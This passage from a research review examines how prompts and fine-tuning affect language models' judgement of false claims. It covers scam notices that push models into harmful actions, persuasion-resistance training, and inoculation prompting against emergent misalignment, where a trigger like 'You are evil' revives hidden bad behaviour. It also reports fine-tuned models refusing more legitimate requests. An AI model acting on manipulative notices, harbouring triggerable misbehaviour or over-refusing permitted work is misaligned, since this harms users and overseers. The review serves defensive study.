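The full briefing helped most with claims that GPT-4o-mini had little information about. The AUC rose by 0.178 for the 108 false claims on which the model reported no factual basis for a judgement, and by 0.082 for the 122 on which it reported relevant general knowledge. Guo and colleagues suggest that the model uses signs of persuasion in place of missing facts. That is plausible, but the model also had more room to improve on the claims it had less information about.

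The p-value for the effect on the gap, about 3 × 10⁻⁴⁴, shows only that one model responded consistently in 50 roles. It doesn't measure how much the result would vary with other claims, and this test had only 40 true claims, which covered eight topics.

### When the technique list made judgement worse

Guo and colleagues repeated the experiment with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a small Google model. For this comparison they used only the false claims for which each model reported no factual basis, so the figures for GPT-4o-mini differ from those above.

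| Briefing | GPT-4o-mini gap | GPT-4o-mini AUC | Gemini gap | Gemini AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.28 | 0.601 | 0.88 | 0.680 |
| Accuracy prompt | 0.24 | 0.593 | 1.16 | 0.701 |
| Rule only | 0.41 | 0.626 | 1.29 | 0.742 |
| Technique list | 1.30 | 0.767 | 0.44 | 0.602 |
| Full briefing | 1.66 | 0.777 | 1.96 | 0.812 |

The technique list alone halved the gap between Gemini's average ratings of true and false claims. The average for true claims fell from 5.26 to 4.82, while the average for false ones stayed at 4.38. With the rule added, the average rose to 5.40 for true claims and fell to 3.44 for false ones. The AUC moved in the same direction as the gap, so the rule did change how well Gemini ranked the claims.

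Some of the true claims may have looked suspicious to a model given the list. Several cited the FBI, and many contained striking numbers, such as the 99% of Iranian projectiles that air defences intercepted. The list described appeals to authority as the most common strategy in fact-checked claims, so a model that treats every match as a warning would rate such claims lower.

Anyone who briefs a model on techniques should therefore include the rule, which improved Gemini's judgement and did not worsen GPT-4o-mini's. The text with the rule also contained the accuracy question, so it is less clear which part made the difference. In the experiments by Pennycook and colleagues, a video on emotional manipulation improved people's judgement of truth only when they also received an accuracy prompt. The accuracy question may have had a similar effect here, and testing the technique list with the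 accuracy question but not the rule would help to show whether it did.

Another weakness of the Gemini result is that the model may have recognised many of the true claims, because its training data run to January 2025, after most of the events. The false claims had never circulated. If Gemini did recognise the true claims, the list may have made it less likely to accept facts it had learned, and the rule may have reversed that effect. This would still matter in practice, but the experiment would not be testing how well Gemini judges unfamiliar claims.

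### False claims written from the same list

AI wrote all the false claims and none of the true ones, so a model could have separated them partly by style. The true claims were dry and specific. One gave the theme of the 2024 World Economic Forum, and another named the Paris bridge where the Olympic boat parade began. A reader who knew nothing about either event might still guess that these claims were true, because people seem unlikely to invent such details.

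A bigger problem is how GPT-4o wrote the false claims. For 192 of the 240, its prompt included a list of persuasion strategies, and for 144 of those the list was the same 13 groups that the technique briefing taught. The briefing therefore described the strategies that GPT-4o had been told to use in those 144 claims. The true claims came from ordinary factual sources, with no persuasion added.

This test compares manipulative false items with neutral true ones, so a judge that has only learned to spot manipulation appears to have become better at judging truth. The 48 false claims that GPT-4o wrote without a list would make a fairer test. True claims in loaded language would be better still, because they would show how often the briefing causes false alarms.

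Only the two briefings with the technique list made the model analyse a claim and name its strategies before giving a number. Models often answer better after working through an intermediate step, so the improvement might have come from doing any analysis first, even one unrelated to manipulation techniques. The step does not always help, though, since Gemini named strategies when given the list alone and still judged worse.

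### Analysis without a list of techniques

In the PCoT experiments, models analyse an article's persuasion before judging it. Modzelewski and colleagues also tried a version that gave the model a general definition of persuasion but no list of strategies or techniques to look for, which gives some idea of how much the list contributes.

| Prompt | Average F1, five models |
|---|---|
| Ordinary prompts | 0.711 |
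| General definition of persuasion, then verdict | 0.791 |
| Full list of strategies, analysis and verdict in one step | 0.765 |
| Full list of strategies, then verdict | 0.815 |

About three quarters of the improvement remained without the list. For most of the benefit, then, these models did not need a lesson on particular techniques. They already knew a good deal about persuasion, and the prompt led them to use it. (A higher F1 could also mean that they had become readier to call articles disinformation.)

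PCoT helped little with plain falsehoods. Where the models found no persuasion strategy, the average F1 was 0.392 with PCoT and 0.368 without it, compared with 0.847 and 0.753 where they found at least one. Scores were lower without a strategy partly because F1 tends to be low when few items are disinformation. If a third of all items are disinformation, only about one in eight of those without a strategy would be. Still, PCoT lowered Claude 3 Haiku's F1 on the texts without a strategy from 0.295 to 0.177.

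Prompts about malicious aims can also help. In *MALicious INTent Dataset and Inoculating LLMs for Enhanced Disinformation Detection*, Modzelewski, Sosnowski and colleagues (2026) had models look for five such aims, including undermining trust in public institutions and promoting anti-scientific views, before giving a verdict. Across five models and six datasets, this beat competing prompts by an average of 9% in English, and by more in other languages. Because these aims are not manipulation techniques, the result is another sign that much of the benefit may come from having a model analyse a text before judging it.

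More analysis can also make a model more likely to call items fake. In *Are Rationales Necessary and Sufficient?* (Wang, Miao and colleagues, 2026), reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, called more items fake than ordinary models did. They checked more aspects of each claim and often rejected it over a single apparent problem. A long list of techniques could have the same effect, because it gives a model more chances to find something wrong.

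### The same briefings for 749 people

In July 2026, Guo and colleagues randomly assigned 749 American adults to the same five conditions. People in the two technique groups read about the 13 groups of strategies and practised on three claims with feedback. Everyone then rated 7 true and 13 false claims from the set of 280.

| Briefing | True–false gap | AUC | Rating of true claims | Rating of false claims |
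|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.05 | 0.76 | 5.08 | 3.03 |
| Accuracy prompt | 2.17 | 0.78 | 5.09 | 2.92 |
| Rule only | 1.96 | 0.76 | 5.08 | 3.12 |
| Technique list | 2.15 | 0.79 | 5.09 | 2.94 |
| Full briefing | 2.28 | 0.80 | 5.08 | 2.80 |

The full briefing widened the gap by 0.23 points compared with no briefing, but the difference was not statistically significant (95% confidence interval −0.12 to 0.58). The rise in AUC was barely significant (p = 0.047), and only when three people who had entered through a leaked survey link were excluded. There was a good reason to exclude them, but the result is fragile because it depends on three people out of 752.

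The simulated adults had gained 1.29 points, more than five times as much as the real ones. This gap is a reason not to use simulated people to predict how a lesson will work. The real participants also started from a much stronger position, because they had lived through the events and could remember the Olympics or the bridge collapse, while GPT-4o-mini had no training data on them.

For that reason, the results for unfamiliar claims are more relevant. On claims about topics people said they had not known well, the full briefing widened the gap by 0.42 points (0.03 to 0.80). On familiar claims it made almost no difference (0.04 points, −0.43 to 0.50). The researchers had planned this comparison in advance. The effect of the briefings depended clearly on familiarity (p = 0.0004), although that test covered all five groups together rather than the full briefing alone. The accuracy prompt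 added only 0.07 points on unfamiliar claims.

This is the trial's best evidence that a lesson on techniques can help people judge new claims, but it has weaknesses. People rated their familiarity after the briefing, so the briefing could have influenced their ratings. About 15% of the technique groups dropped out, compared with 8% of the others, so those who stayed may have been more patient. The technique groups also spent longer on the study, with a median of 33 minutes for the full briefing and 26 for no briefing, and some of the gain could come from the extra effort.

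It is also unclear whether people used what they had learned. When they explained their ratings of false claims, they named a taught strategy in 4.1% of explanations after the full briefing and 1.3% without a briefing. The 4.1% is low given that they had practised naming techniques a few minutes earlier, although people can notice a technique without naming it.

The results on suspicion are more encouraging, because the average rating of true claims was almost identical in all five groups. The researchers could rule out a fall of more than about 0.2 standard deviations in any group. The technique list without the rule had made Gemini doubt true claims, but it didn't have that effect on people. However, these claims were also plainly worded, so the trial doesn't show how people would have rated a true claim that used fear or a false dichotomy.

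### The same knowledge in the hands of a liar

Describing what makes false claims believable could also help someone write them. To measure this risk, Guo and colleagues had GPT-4o write 2,000 false claims, some with knowledge of persuasion strategies and some without, and had simulated adults rate them.

Giving the writer this knowledge raised the average believability of its claims from 2.68 to as much as 2.94. Fact-checked claims that had circulated about the same events still scored higher, at 3.13. When the simulated readers received the full briefing, their ratings of the generated claims fell by 0.60 on average, which more than outweighed the writer's gain. Ratings also fell by a similar amount in a smaller sample with Gemini 2.5 Flash.

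This test contained no true claims, so by itself it cannot show whether the briefing improved judgement or only increased suspicion. It also involved no human readers, and a claim that persuades a simulated adult may not persuade a real one. To limit misuse, the researchers share the text of the technique briefing and the instructions for writing the claims only on request.

### Plain warnings and worked examples

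Kanaan and colleagues based their prompts more closely on inoculation theory. Their 44-word forewarning said that fraudsters often use urgent deadlines, account checks and fees, and told the model to verify such claims through an official channel before acting. Two prebunks of about 200 words each combined a warning with AI-generated examples of misleading content and a refutation. One used examples written like news reports, and the other used notices like those in the test. The control was an unrelated message of similar length.

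The models then took the test with 196 false notices and their genuine counterparts, rating each notice before acting. The table shows how often they carried out harmful requests after each message, and genuine requests with and without the forewarning.

| Model | Harmful, unrelated message | Harmful, forewarning | Harmful, report examples | Harmful, notice examples | Genuine, no message | Genuine, forewarning |
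|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 74% | 53% | 62% | 63% | 96% | 78% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 87% | 79% | 81% | 82% | 99% | 97% |
| Qwen3-14B | 99% | 97% | 99% | 99% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma-2-27B | 73% | 52% | 56% | 57% | 99% | 92% |
| Gemini-3.6-Flash | 29% | 7% | 16% | 11% | 89% | 48% |

The forewarning significantly reduced harmful action in four of the five models. Neither prebunk beat it in any model, even when the examples had the same format as the notices in the test.

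The forewarning also made both models more reluctant to act on any request, including genuine ones. The share of harmful requests that Gemini carried out fell by 22 percentage points, but the share of genuine ones fell by 41. With genuine requests carried out counted as hits and harmful ones as false alarms, Gemini's d′ fell from 1.78 without a message to 1.43 with the forewarning, and Llama's fell from 1.08 to 0.70. Chance could explain these falls, but there is no sign that either model became better at choosing when to act. Whether the added reluctance is worthwhile depends on the stakes, since refusing to pay a fraudster prevents far more harm than refusing to add a calendar entry causes.

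The forewarning worked better against the kinds of fraud it described. In Gemma-2-27B, it reduced harmful action from 34% to 6% for notices about payments and login details, but only from 98% to 82% for notices about schedules, places and procedures. The model may have recognised the fees and account checks that the warning described, although even without the warning it took harmful action less often on notices about payments and login details.

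All three messages made the models' credibility ratings of these notices more accurate, raising AUC by 0.02 to 0.20. Even Qwen rated the false notices more accurately, but it still carried out nearly all of their requests. Reminding the models of the rating they had just given reduced harmful action about as much, on average, as the forewarning did.

### More suspicion from almost any message

In a separate test, Kanaan and colleagues measured how different messages affected discrimination and response bias. Three models rated 250 AI-written news-style passages and 250 items that restated guidance from public agencies. The table gives the AUC, with the criterion shift in brackets, where a positive shift means more suspicion.

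| Message | Gemma-2-27B | Llama-3.1-8B | GPT-OSS-20B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.755 | 0.672 | 0.726 |
| Forewarning | 0.816 (+0.09) | 0.713 (+0.14) | 0.750 (+0.35) |
| Unrelated message | 0.679 (+0.14) | 0.671 (+0.28) | 0.710 (+0.37) |
| AI-written examples | 0.683 (+0.12) | 0.674 (+0.31) | 0.759 (+0.38) |
| Fact-checked examples | 0.827 (−0.02) | 0.675 (−0.28) | 0.707 (+0.04) |
| General call for scepticism | 0.789 (0.00) | 0.672 (−0.04) | 0.821 (+1.36) |

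The AI-written examples made all three models more suspicious, but so did a message that had nothing to do with deception, and by about the same amount. In Gemma, both messages also lowered the AUC. An experiment without an unrelated message would have credited the examples with an effect that almost any extra text seems to produce. (The experiments by Guo and colleagues had no such control, though their accuracy prompt and their rule show that not every addition raises the AUC.)

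Prompts can have the same effect on other judgements. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) uses d′ and c to analyse how models refuse unsafe requests, and finds that system prompts change how readily models refuse more than how well they distinguish unsafe requests from safe ones.

However, the AUC figures in the table do not measure how well the models told truth from falsehood. Two people checked 150 of the AI-written passages and found 114 true, 28 impossible to verify, 8 misleading and none demonstrably false. The generating models had been asked for misinformation but had mostly produced plausible news, so a model that gave these passages high ratings was often right.

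The same flaw also weakened the lesson, because the AI-written examples came from the same source. One described transport agencies adding buses to polling stations on election day, and a model learns little about deception by learning to distrust such a story. The test therefore shows how easily a prompt can increase suspicion, but it is a poor test of whether good examples of manipulation improve judgement.

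### A list in one case, examples in the other

The conflict between the two teams comes partly from what they taught. A list names and defines general patterns, while an example shows one case and leaves the model to work out which features matter. If the example contains no real deception, the model has nothing useful to find.

A smaller experiment by Kanaan and colleagues came closer to teaching techniques. They added a worked example to the forewarning, about a county office that supposedly required voters to reconfirm their registration within 60 days. They labelled the techniques in it "procedural confusion" and "manufactured urgency". They then showed each model 20 false notices, five times each.

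| Model | Harmful action, no message | Forewarning | Forewarning and labelled example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-27B | 77% | 44% | 23% |
| Gemma-2-9B | not listed here | 38% | 36% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 52% | 20% | 32% |

The labelled example worked better than the plain forewarning in Gemma-2-27B, about as well in Gemma-2-9B and worse in Llama. Both messages roughly halved harmful action in Gemma-2-9B. In Llama, both also reduced action on genuine requests. Even the result in Gemma-2-27B doesn't show that the labels helped, because the experiment didn't test the same example without labels.

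Differences in the test material explain at least as much of the conflict between the two studies as differences in the lessons do. The false claims that Guo and colleagues used were full of the strategies that the list taught, while the AI-written passages that Kanaan and colleagues used were mostly accurate and so contained little manipulation to detect. The prebunks did improve the models' credibility ratings of false notices, so the two teams broadly agree on that point. The most clearly disappointing result from Kanaan and colleagues concerns action, which Guo and colleagues did not measure.

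The teams also compared their lessons with different alternatives. An accuracy prompt is an instruction to consider whether a claim is true, and a forewarning is an instruction to expect deception. The technique list easily beat the accuracy prompt in GPT-4o-mini, but nobody has compared it with a forewarning on the same claims. A fair comparison would also need the naming step in every condition, an unrelated message of the same length as a control, and true claims that use the listed techniques.

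## Experiments that fine-tune language models on false content

Fine-tuning should have a lasting effect on a model, unlike a briefing. Researchers who have tried it as a defence have mostly trained models on false claims, scam notices or misleading arguments, each paired with a suitable response. These training examples seldom identify the technique a message uses, so it is often hard to tell what a successful model has learned.

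### False claims paired with corrections

In arguing for model immunisation, Raza and colleagues list six patterns of wording that models pick up from misinformation on the web. These include vague attribution ("some experts believe"), invented citations, and false balance, which presents a fringe view as equal to a well-supported one. A model could therefore answer a factual question correctly and still produce misinformation when a prompt uses one of these patterns.

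The researchers collected 1,611 false claims about politics, health and science from fact-checkers and paired each with a correction. They mixed these with 30,609 questions and answers from SQuAD, a collection based on Wikipedia passages, so the false claims made up 5% of the examples. They trained four small open models on this mixture, and training each one took about two hours on a single graphics processor.

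The table shows the share of 200 new false claims that each model rejected, and its accuracy on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that tests whether models repeat common falsehoods.

| Model | Rejection before | Rejection after | TruthfulQA before | TruthfulQA after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 41.5% | 68.0% | 38.2% | 47.6% |
| Llama-2-7B | 43.0% | 74.5% | 35.1% | 48.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 47.5% | 79.0% | 42.3% | 55.8% |
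| Llama-3-8B | 51.0% | 82.5% | 44.7% | 58.2% |
| Average | 45.8% | 76.0% | 40.1% | 52.5% |

By an odd coincidence, three of the four models each rejected 63 more claims, a gain of 31.5 points. Scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell by only half a point on average.

Raza and colleagues also varied the share of false claims in Mistral-7B's fine-tuning data. A 2% share raised rejection from 47.5% to 64.5%, more than half of the gain from a 5% share. A 20% share raised rejection to 85.0% but lowered the MMLU score by about three points. They recommend between 5% and 10%.

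### Learned patterns or general suspicion

Raza and colleagues then trained on health claims alone and tested on all three subjects. The rejection rate was 84.2% for health, 61.8% for politics and 68.5% for science. They took this as a sign that the model had learned patterns common to false claims, since health corrections contain few facts about politics.

That explanation is possible, but the experiment gives no rejection rates for each subject before training. The average rejection rate for all four models on the mixed set was about 46%. If the untrained model had already rejected that share of the political and scientific claims, health training added about 19 points on those subjects, half of what it added on health. If the untrained model had rejected 60% of them, health training added almost nothing on those subjects.

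Even a real gain could come from the model becoming suspicious of all claims. The researchers measured rejection on false claims only, so a model that had learned to reject everything would have scored 100%. This is a serious possibility because the truthful training examples were questions with answers, not true claims labelled "true". A model could therefore learn to answer questions normally and to correct any claim stated on its own. Raza and colleagues describe the method as training a way of responding, not teaching the model to classify claims as true or false.

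In signal detection theory, a rise in rejection from 45.8% to 76.0% equals a shift of about 0.81 standard deviations in the criterion. If the untrained models wrongly rejected 20% of true claims (a hypothetical rate), the same shift would raise that to about 49%, assuming no change in their ability to tell true claims from false ones. The paper lists excessive refusal as a risk and leaves it to future work.

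The TruthfulQA results show that the models gave better answers to questions as well as rejecting more claims, which is some evidence that they learned more than refusal. However, the wrong answers in that test are mostly popular misconceptions, so a more sceptical model might well score higher without knowing more.

The models may also have learned many of the answers before fine-tuning. LIAR, the source of the political claims, dates from 2017, years before any of these models were trained, and many web articles debunk the same claims. Fine-tuning might have taught the models to use what they had already learned. The quick gain from a small dose fits that explanation, because a model needs far fewer examples to learn how to respond than to learn a large number of facts.

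The experiment also lacks a model fine-tuned on SQuAD alone. The "0%" dose is the original model with no extra training, so part of the change could come from the truthful material or from fine-tuning in general.

The researchers could test whether patterns matter by sorting the 200 claims into those that use one of the six patterns and those that don't. If the models had learned the patterns, rejection should rise most for claims that contain them, including true ones. General suspicion would raise rejection about equally in both groups. Raza and colleagues call for training collections with labelled patterns but did not use one in this experiment.

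### Corrections that share one flaw

*When helpfulness backfires* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2025) provides better evidence that corrections can carry over to other subjects. The researchers asked five models for medical information that any of them could have recognised as false. Each request treated two names for one drug as two different drugs, for example by asking why acetaminophen is safer than Tylenol. The team had shown in an earlier study that the models could match such names almost perfectly, yet GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o and GPT-4 complied with all 50 requests.

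The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3-8B on 300 such requests paired with clear refusals, and tested them on drugs and subjects outside the training set. On 100 requests about cancer drugs, GPT-4o-mini's rejection rate rose from 12% to 100%, and Llama's from 30% to 99%. GPT-4o-mini gave the correct reason in 79 cases and Llama in 70. Both models also rejected many more requests containing the same mistake about performers, writers with pen names and places.

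This is transfer to a new topic, the third step on the ladder, and blind refusal would not easily account for the correct explanations. But every request in training and testing relied on the same false distinction between two names for one thing. The models already knew the relevant facts and learned when to apply them, which is closer to recognising a false premise than to memorising corrections, although nobody labelled the technique. The result does not show that a model corrected on pine-needle tea would reject the rumour about the inhaler.

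Fine-tuning also made the models less helpful. Given 20 logical requests each, GPT-4o-mini complied with 15 and Llama with 12. Chen and colleagues conclude that the models did not refuse too much, because each refusal came with an explanation that the request might be unrealistic. A user whose reasonable request was refused would probably still find the refusal excessive. Twenty requests are too few to estimate compliance precisely, and Llama's true rate could be anywhere from about 36% to 81%. But the fine-tuned models did refuse more often than the original ones.

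Scores on ten general and biomedical benchmarks hardly changed, so standard tests of knowledge can miss this kind of damage. The stable MMLU scores in the immunisation experiment are therefore weak evidence that the model still handles true claims correctly.

### Refusing to act on false notices

Kanaan and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B on false and genuine notices like those in their prompt experiments, and measured the effect on each kind. The training data contained 249 false notices, for which the right response was to take no action, and 249 genuine ones, for which it was to carry out the request. A control version of each model received the same amount of training, but only on genuine notices. They trained each version three times.

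The test set contained 204 archived attacks (104 from fact-checked claims and 100 from scam text messages) and 203 genuine requests. The table gives the percentage of requests the models carried out.

| Model and test | Harmful, untrained | Harmful, control | Harmful, defended | Genuine, untrained | Genuine, defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, rating first | 77.5 | 97.2 | 27.3 | 97.5 | 96.6 |
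| Llama, no rating | 92.2 | 97.9 | 70.9 | 97.5 | 99.3 |
| Gemma, rating first | 86.8 | 98.7 | 15.5 | 97.5 | 83.9 |
| Gemma, no rating | 93.6 | 98.7 | 43.8 | 97.5 | 99.0 |

When the models rated each message's credibility first, the defended versions carried out 27% and 16% of the harmful requests, against 97% and 99% for the controls. Those differences are larger than the benefit over leaving the models alone, because the control training itself made both models more willing to act on false notices. Compared with the untrained models, the reductions were about 50 points for Llama and 71 for Gemma. (The rise in the controls is a warning for developers who fine-tune a model only on tasks that it should carry out.)

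Without the rating question, the protection was much weaker. Llama still carried out 71% of harmful requests, and its results varied so much between the three training runs that the 95% interval for the difference from the control extends from a 62-point reduction to an 8-point increase. These figures are more realistic for ordinary use.

Yet the models did become more selective. In the rating-first test, d′, which measures how well a model tells genuine requests from harmful ones, rose from 0.84 to 2.01 in Gemma and from 1.20 to 2.43 in Llama, whereas a forewarning in the prompt had lowered it. However, the defended Gemma model refused about one in six genuine requests when it gave a rating first. Adding a prebunk to the prompt reduced harmful action further, to 13% in Llama and 7% in Gemma, but the share of genuine requests they carried out also fell, to 76% and 72% respectively. The researchers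 advise against the combination.

It is unclear what the models had learned to recognise. The correct reply to all 249 false notices was the same sentence, which said that the message "shows signs of being false or a scam" and recommended checking through an official channel. The sentence did not correct the claim or name a technique. Memorised verdicts cannot explain the results, because the false notices were AI-written and mostly came from fictional organisations, whereas the test used scams and rumours that had really circulated.

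In one training pair, the false notice says that a university is closing for two weeks and that students must reapply for financial aid by 5 p.m. that day or lose it, while the genuine one announces that registration is open for a volunteer fair. The models may have told these apart by the deadline and the threat, which are common manipulation techniques. But real universities also set deadlines for financial aid, and a model that had learned to refuse every urgent message would wrongly refuse a genuine one. A fairer test would pair each attack with a genuine notice that is equally urgent and asks for the same action.

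### Training models to resist persuasion

Users may also argue persistently for false claims in conversation with a chatbot. Tan, Chin and colleagues (2025), in *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs*, tested models in such conversations with multiple-choice questions on knowledge and safety. The other side argued for a wrong answer over three turns if the model had first answered correctly, and for the right answer if it had not. The arguments took seven forms: simple repetition and appeals to logic, evidence, experts, authorities, positive emotion and negative emotion.

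On the knowledge questions, Llama-3.1-8B gave up 97% of its correct answers when challenged and accepted 99% of valid corrections. The researchers trained it with direct preference optimisation, which uses pairs of replies to the same message and makes the preferred one more likely. One version rewarded only resistance to misleading arguments, while the balanced version also rewarded accepting correct ones. A third approach replaced training with a prompt telling the model to be cautious and to accept correct information.

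| Llama-3.1-8B | Right answers abandoned, knowledge | Wrong answers corrected, knowledge | Right answers abandoned, safety | Wrong answers corrected, safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 97% | 99% | 94% | 72% |
| Cautious prompt | 95% | 99% | 81% | 87% |
| Resistance only | 7% | 14% | 1% | 1% |
| Balanced training | 74% | 89% | 14% | 70% |

After resistance training, the model stopped changing its answers, whether or not the argument against them was misleading. A test that used only misleading arguments would have made this look like an almost complete success. With accepted corrections counted as hits and abandoned right answers as false alarms, d′ on the knowledge questions was 0.41 before resistance training and 0.44 after it. Balanced training raised it to 0.62, a small gain. These values are rough because the hits and false alarms come from different questions, and a model may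 be easier to move on questions it initially got wrong.

The improvement on safety questions was much larger. The original model gave up right answers more readily than wrong ones, so its d′ was about −1.0, and balanced training raised it to about 1.6. However, the right answer to these questions is always the safe one, and the trained model chose it more often even before anyone argued, 89% of the time, up from 72%. It may have learned to prefer safe answers more than it learned to weigh arguments.

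Unlike most lessons on manipulation, the balanced training used each kind of appeal to support right answers as well as wrong ones, so a model could not use the kind of appeal to tell which answer was correct. Anything a model learned from this data had to concern the answer or the content of the argument. Tan and colleagues used the same seven forms of argument in training and testing, so their results do not show whether the training would carry over to another technique.

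An earlier experiment by Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024), in *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*, gives a better idea of what balanced training teaches. They had two small models debate trivia questions. At each turn, the program generated several possible replies, for instance one that accepted the other model's argument and one that resisted it, and followed each to see where the conversation went. A reply earned one point if its own answer was right, plus all the points of the replies that followed from it:

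score(reply) = correct(reply) + sum of score(next replies)

A reply such as "I disagree" might score two points without containing an answer, because it led to two right answers. The researchers used these scores to choose the preferred reply in each pair.

They tested the trained models on questions from other collections, with arguments for false answers. Llama-3.1-70B adopted the false answer 61% of the time before training, 23% after balanced training and 15% after training only to resist. Resistance training again looked best when all the arguments were misleading. A test with equal numbers of misleading arguments and valid corrections gave a different result:

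| Llama-3.1-70B | Right after a misleading argument | Right after a valid correction |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 54.5% | 61.5% |
| Trained only to accept | 41.7% | 66.2% |
| Trained only to resist | 50.7% | 13.7% |
| Balanced training | 80.4% | 68.7% |

The version trained to resist did not do better than the original on misleading arguments. This may be partly because it learned to refuse to answer questions in some training runs. The balanced version improved on both measures, so a general resistance to persuasion cannot explain its results.

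Stengel-Eskin and colleagues then examined what led the balanced model to change its answer, using the smaller Llama-3.1-8B. They tried to predict each decision from six features, including how confident each side sounded and the probability the model assigned to each answer. Only the two probabilities were significant predictors, and those two alone predicted about 96% of the decisions. The model kept its answer when it assigned that answer a higher probability than the alternative, and otherwise switched.

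This is a sensible way to handle an argument, but it depends on what the model already knows. The model's sense of what is plausible can help with a trivia question whose answer is in its training data, but it helps much less with a claim about an event after the training cutoff, such as a rumour that a particular school has closed. The wording may then be one of the few clues available, which fits Guo and colleagues' finding that their technique briefing helped most with unfamiliar claims. The analysis did not include the type of argument as a feature, so it cannot rule out that techniques had some influence.

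Asking a model to assess itself is not a reliable substitute for training. Huang, Kwak and An (2026), in *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?*, found that models gave up correct beliefs sooner when they also had to state how confident they were. In the experiments on false notices, however, a question about the message's credibility made most models more careful. This may be because the credibility question directs attention to the message, while stating confidence directs it to the model's own doubts.

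### The missing comparison

None of these studies compares claim-level and technique-level fine-tuning on the same model. None trains a model to explain manipulation techniques and then measures how well it separates new false claims from new true ones. The classifiers trained on technique labels come closest, but researchers mostly tested them on detecting techniques or propaganda.

A simple comparison could train two copies of a model on the same messages, one to reply with a correction and the other to explain the manipulation technique. A third copy should learn an unrelated task with those messages, such as summarising them, because the controls for the false-notice experiment show how much fine-tuning alone can change a model's behaviour.

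All three copies would also need true messages and messages without any technique, so that they could learn when not to object.

### Inoculation prompting

In 2026, Sander van der Linden and Yara Kyrychenko, psychologists at Cambridge, called on developers to immunise language models against misinformation. Their comment in *The Lancet Digital Health* accompanied the large study of false medical claims by Omar and colleagues. According to HealthExec's *Large-language AI models aren't immune to medical misinformation*, they recommend "inoculation prompting", a method from AI safety research. Despite its name, the method works quite differently from psychological inoculation.

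Inoculation prompting is meant to stop a model from making a habit of bad behaviour in its fine-tuning data. Developers instruct the model to behave badly during fine-tuning, using examples that show the behaviour at full strength without refuting it. A model trained on answers that recommend pine-needle tea for pneumonia may become more inclined to give false medical advice in general. If each example also includes an instruction to write health misinformation, the model can produce the same answers by following the instruction, so training is less likely to change how it behaves without one. Developers leave the instruction out when people use the model.

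Two papers with the same main title introduced the method in October 2025. One of them, *Inoculation Prompting: Eliciting traits from LLMs during training can suppress them at test-time*, trained models on code with security flaws. Such training can produce "emergent misalignment", in which a model that has learned one narrow kind of bad behaviour also behaves badly in unrelated conversations. When the training examples included a prompt describing the model as a malicious, evil assistant, the trained model did not show this wider bad behaviour under ordinary prompts.

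The models had still learned it. The prompt "You are evil" brought it back fairly easily, and even the statement "You write insecure code" did so to some extent. A model trained this way on health misinformation might be truthful by default but still give false advice when a prompt contained certain wording.

The other paper, *Inoculation Prompting: Instructing LLMs to misbehave at train-time improves test-time alignment* (2025), gives a rule for choosing the instruction. The more strongly an instruction brings out the bad behaviour before training, the less of it remains after training. Developers can therefore test many instructions on the original model and pick a strong one without doing a training run for each.

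Finding a strong instruction can be difficult with models that already refuse harmful requests. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) reports that, possibly for this reason, instructions often failed to bring out the behaviour in experiments that included bad medical advice. The researchers generated ten new versions of one instruction, and the best asked the model to play "a villainous and wicked advisor". An instruction that simply asks a cautious model to write health misinformation might also fail.

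Van der Linden and Kyrychenko suggest that the method could do more than prevent a bad habit. Training on false health claims under such an instruction, they propose, could improve a model's understanding of misinformation, so that it would challenge false claims when asked to be helpful. They report no results of their own. A model that has practised writing misinformation could plausibly recognise it better, but writing a false claim on request does not require finding the error in someone else's. Adding false claims to the training data for this purpose also creates a new risk, because a weak instruction could leave the model more inclined to repeat them.
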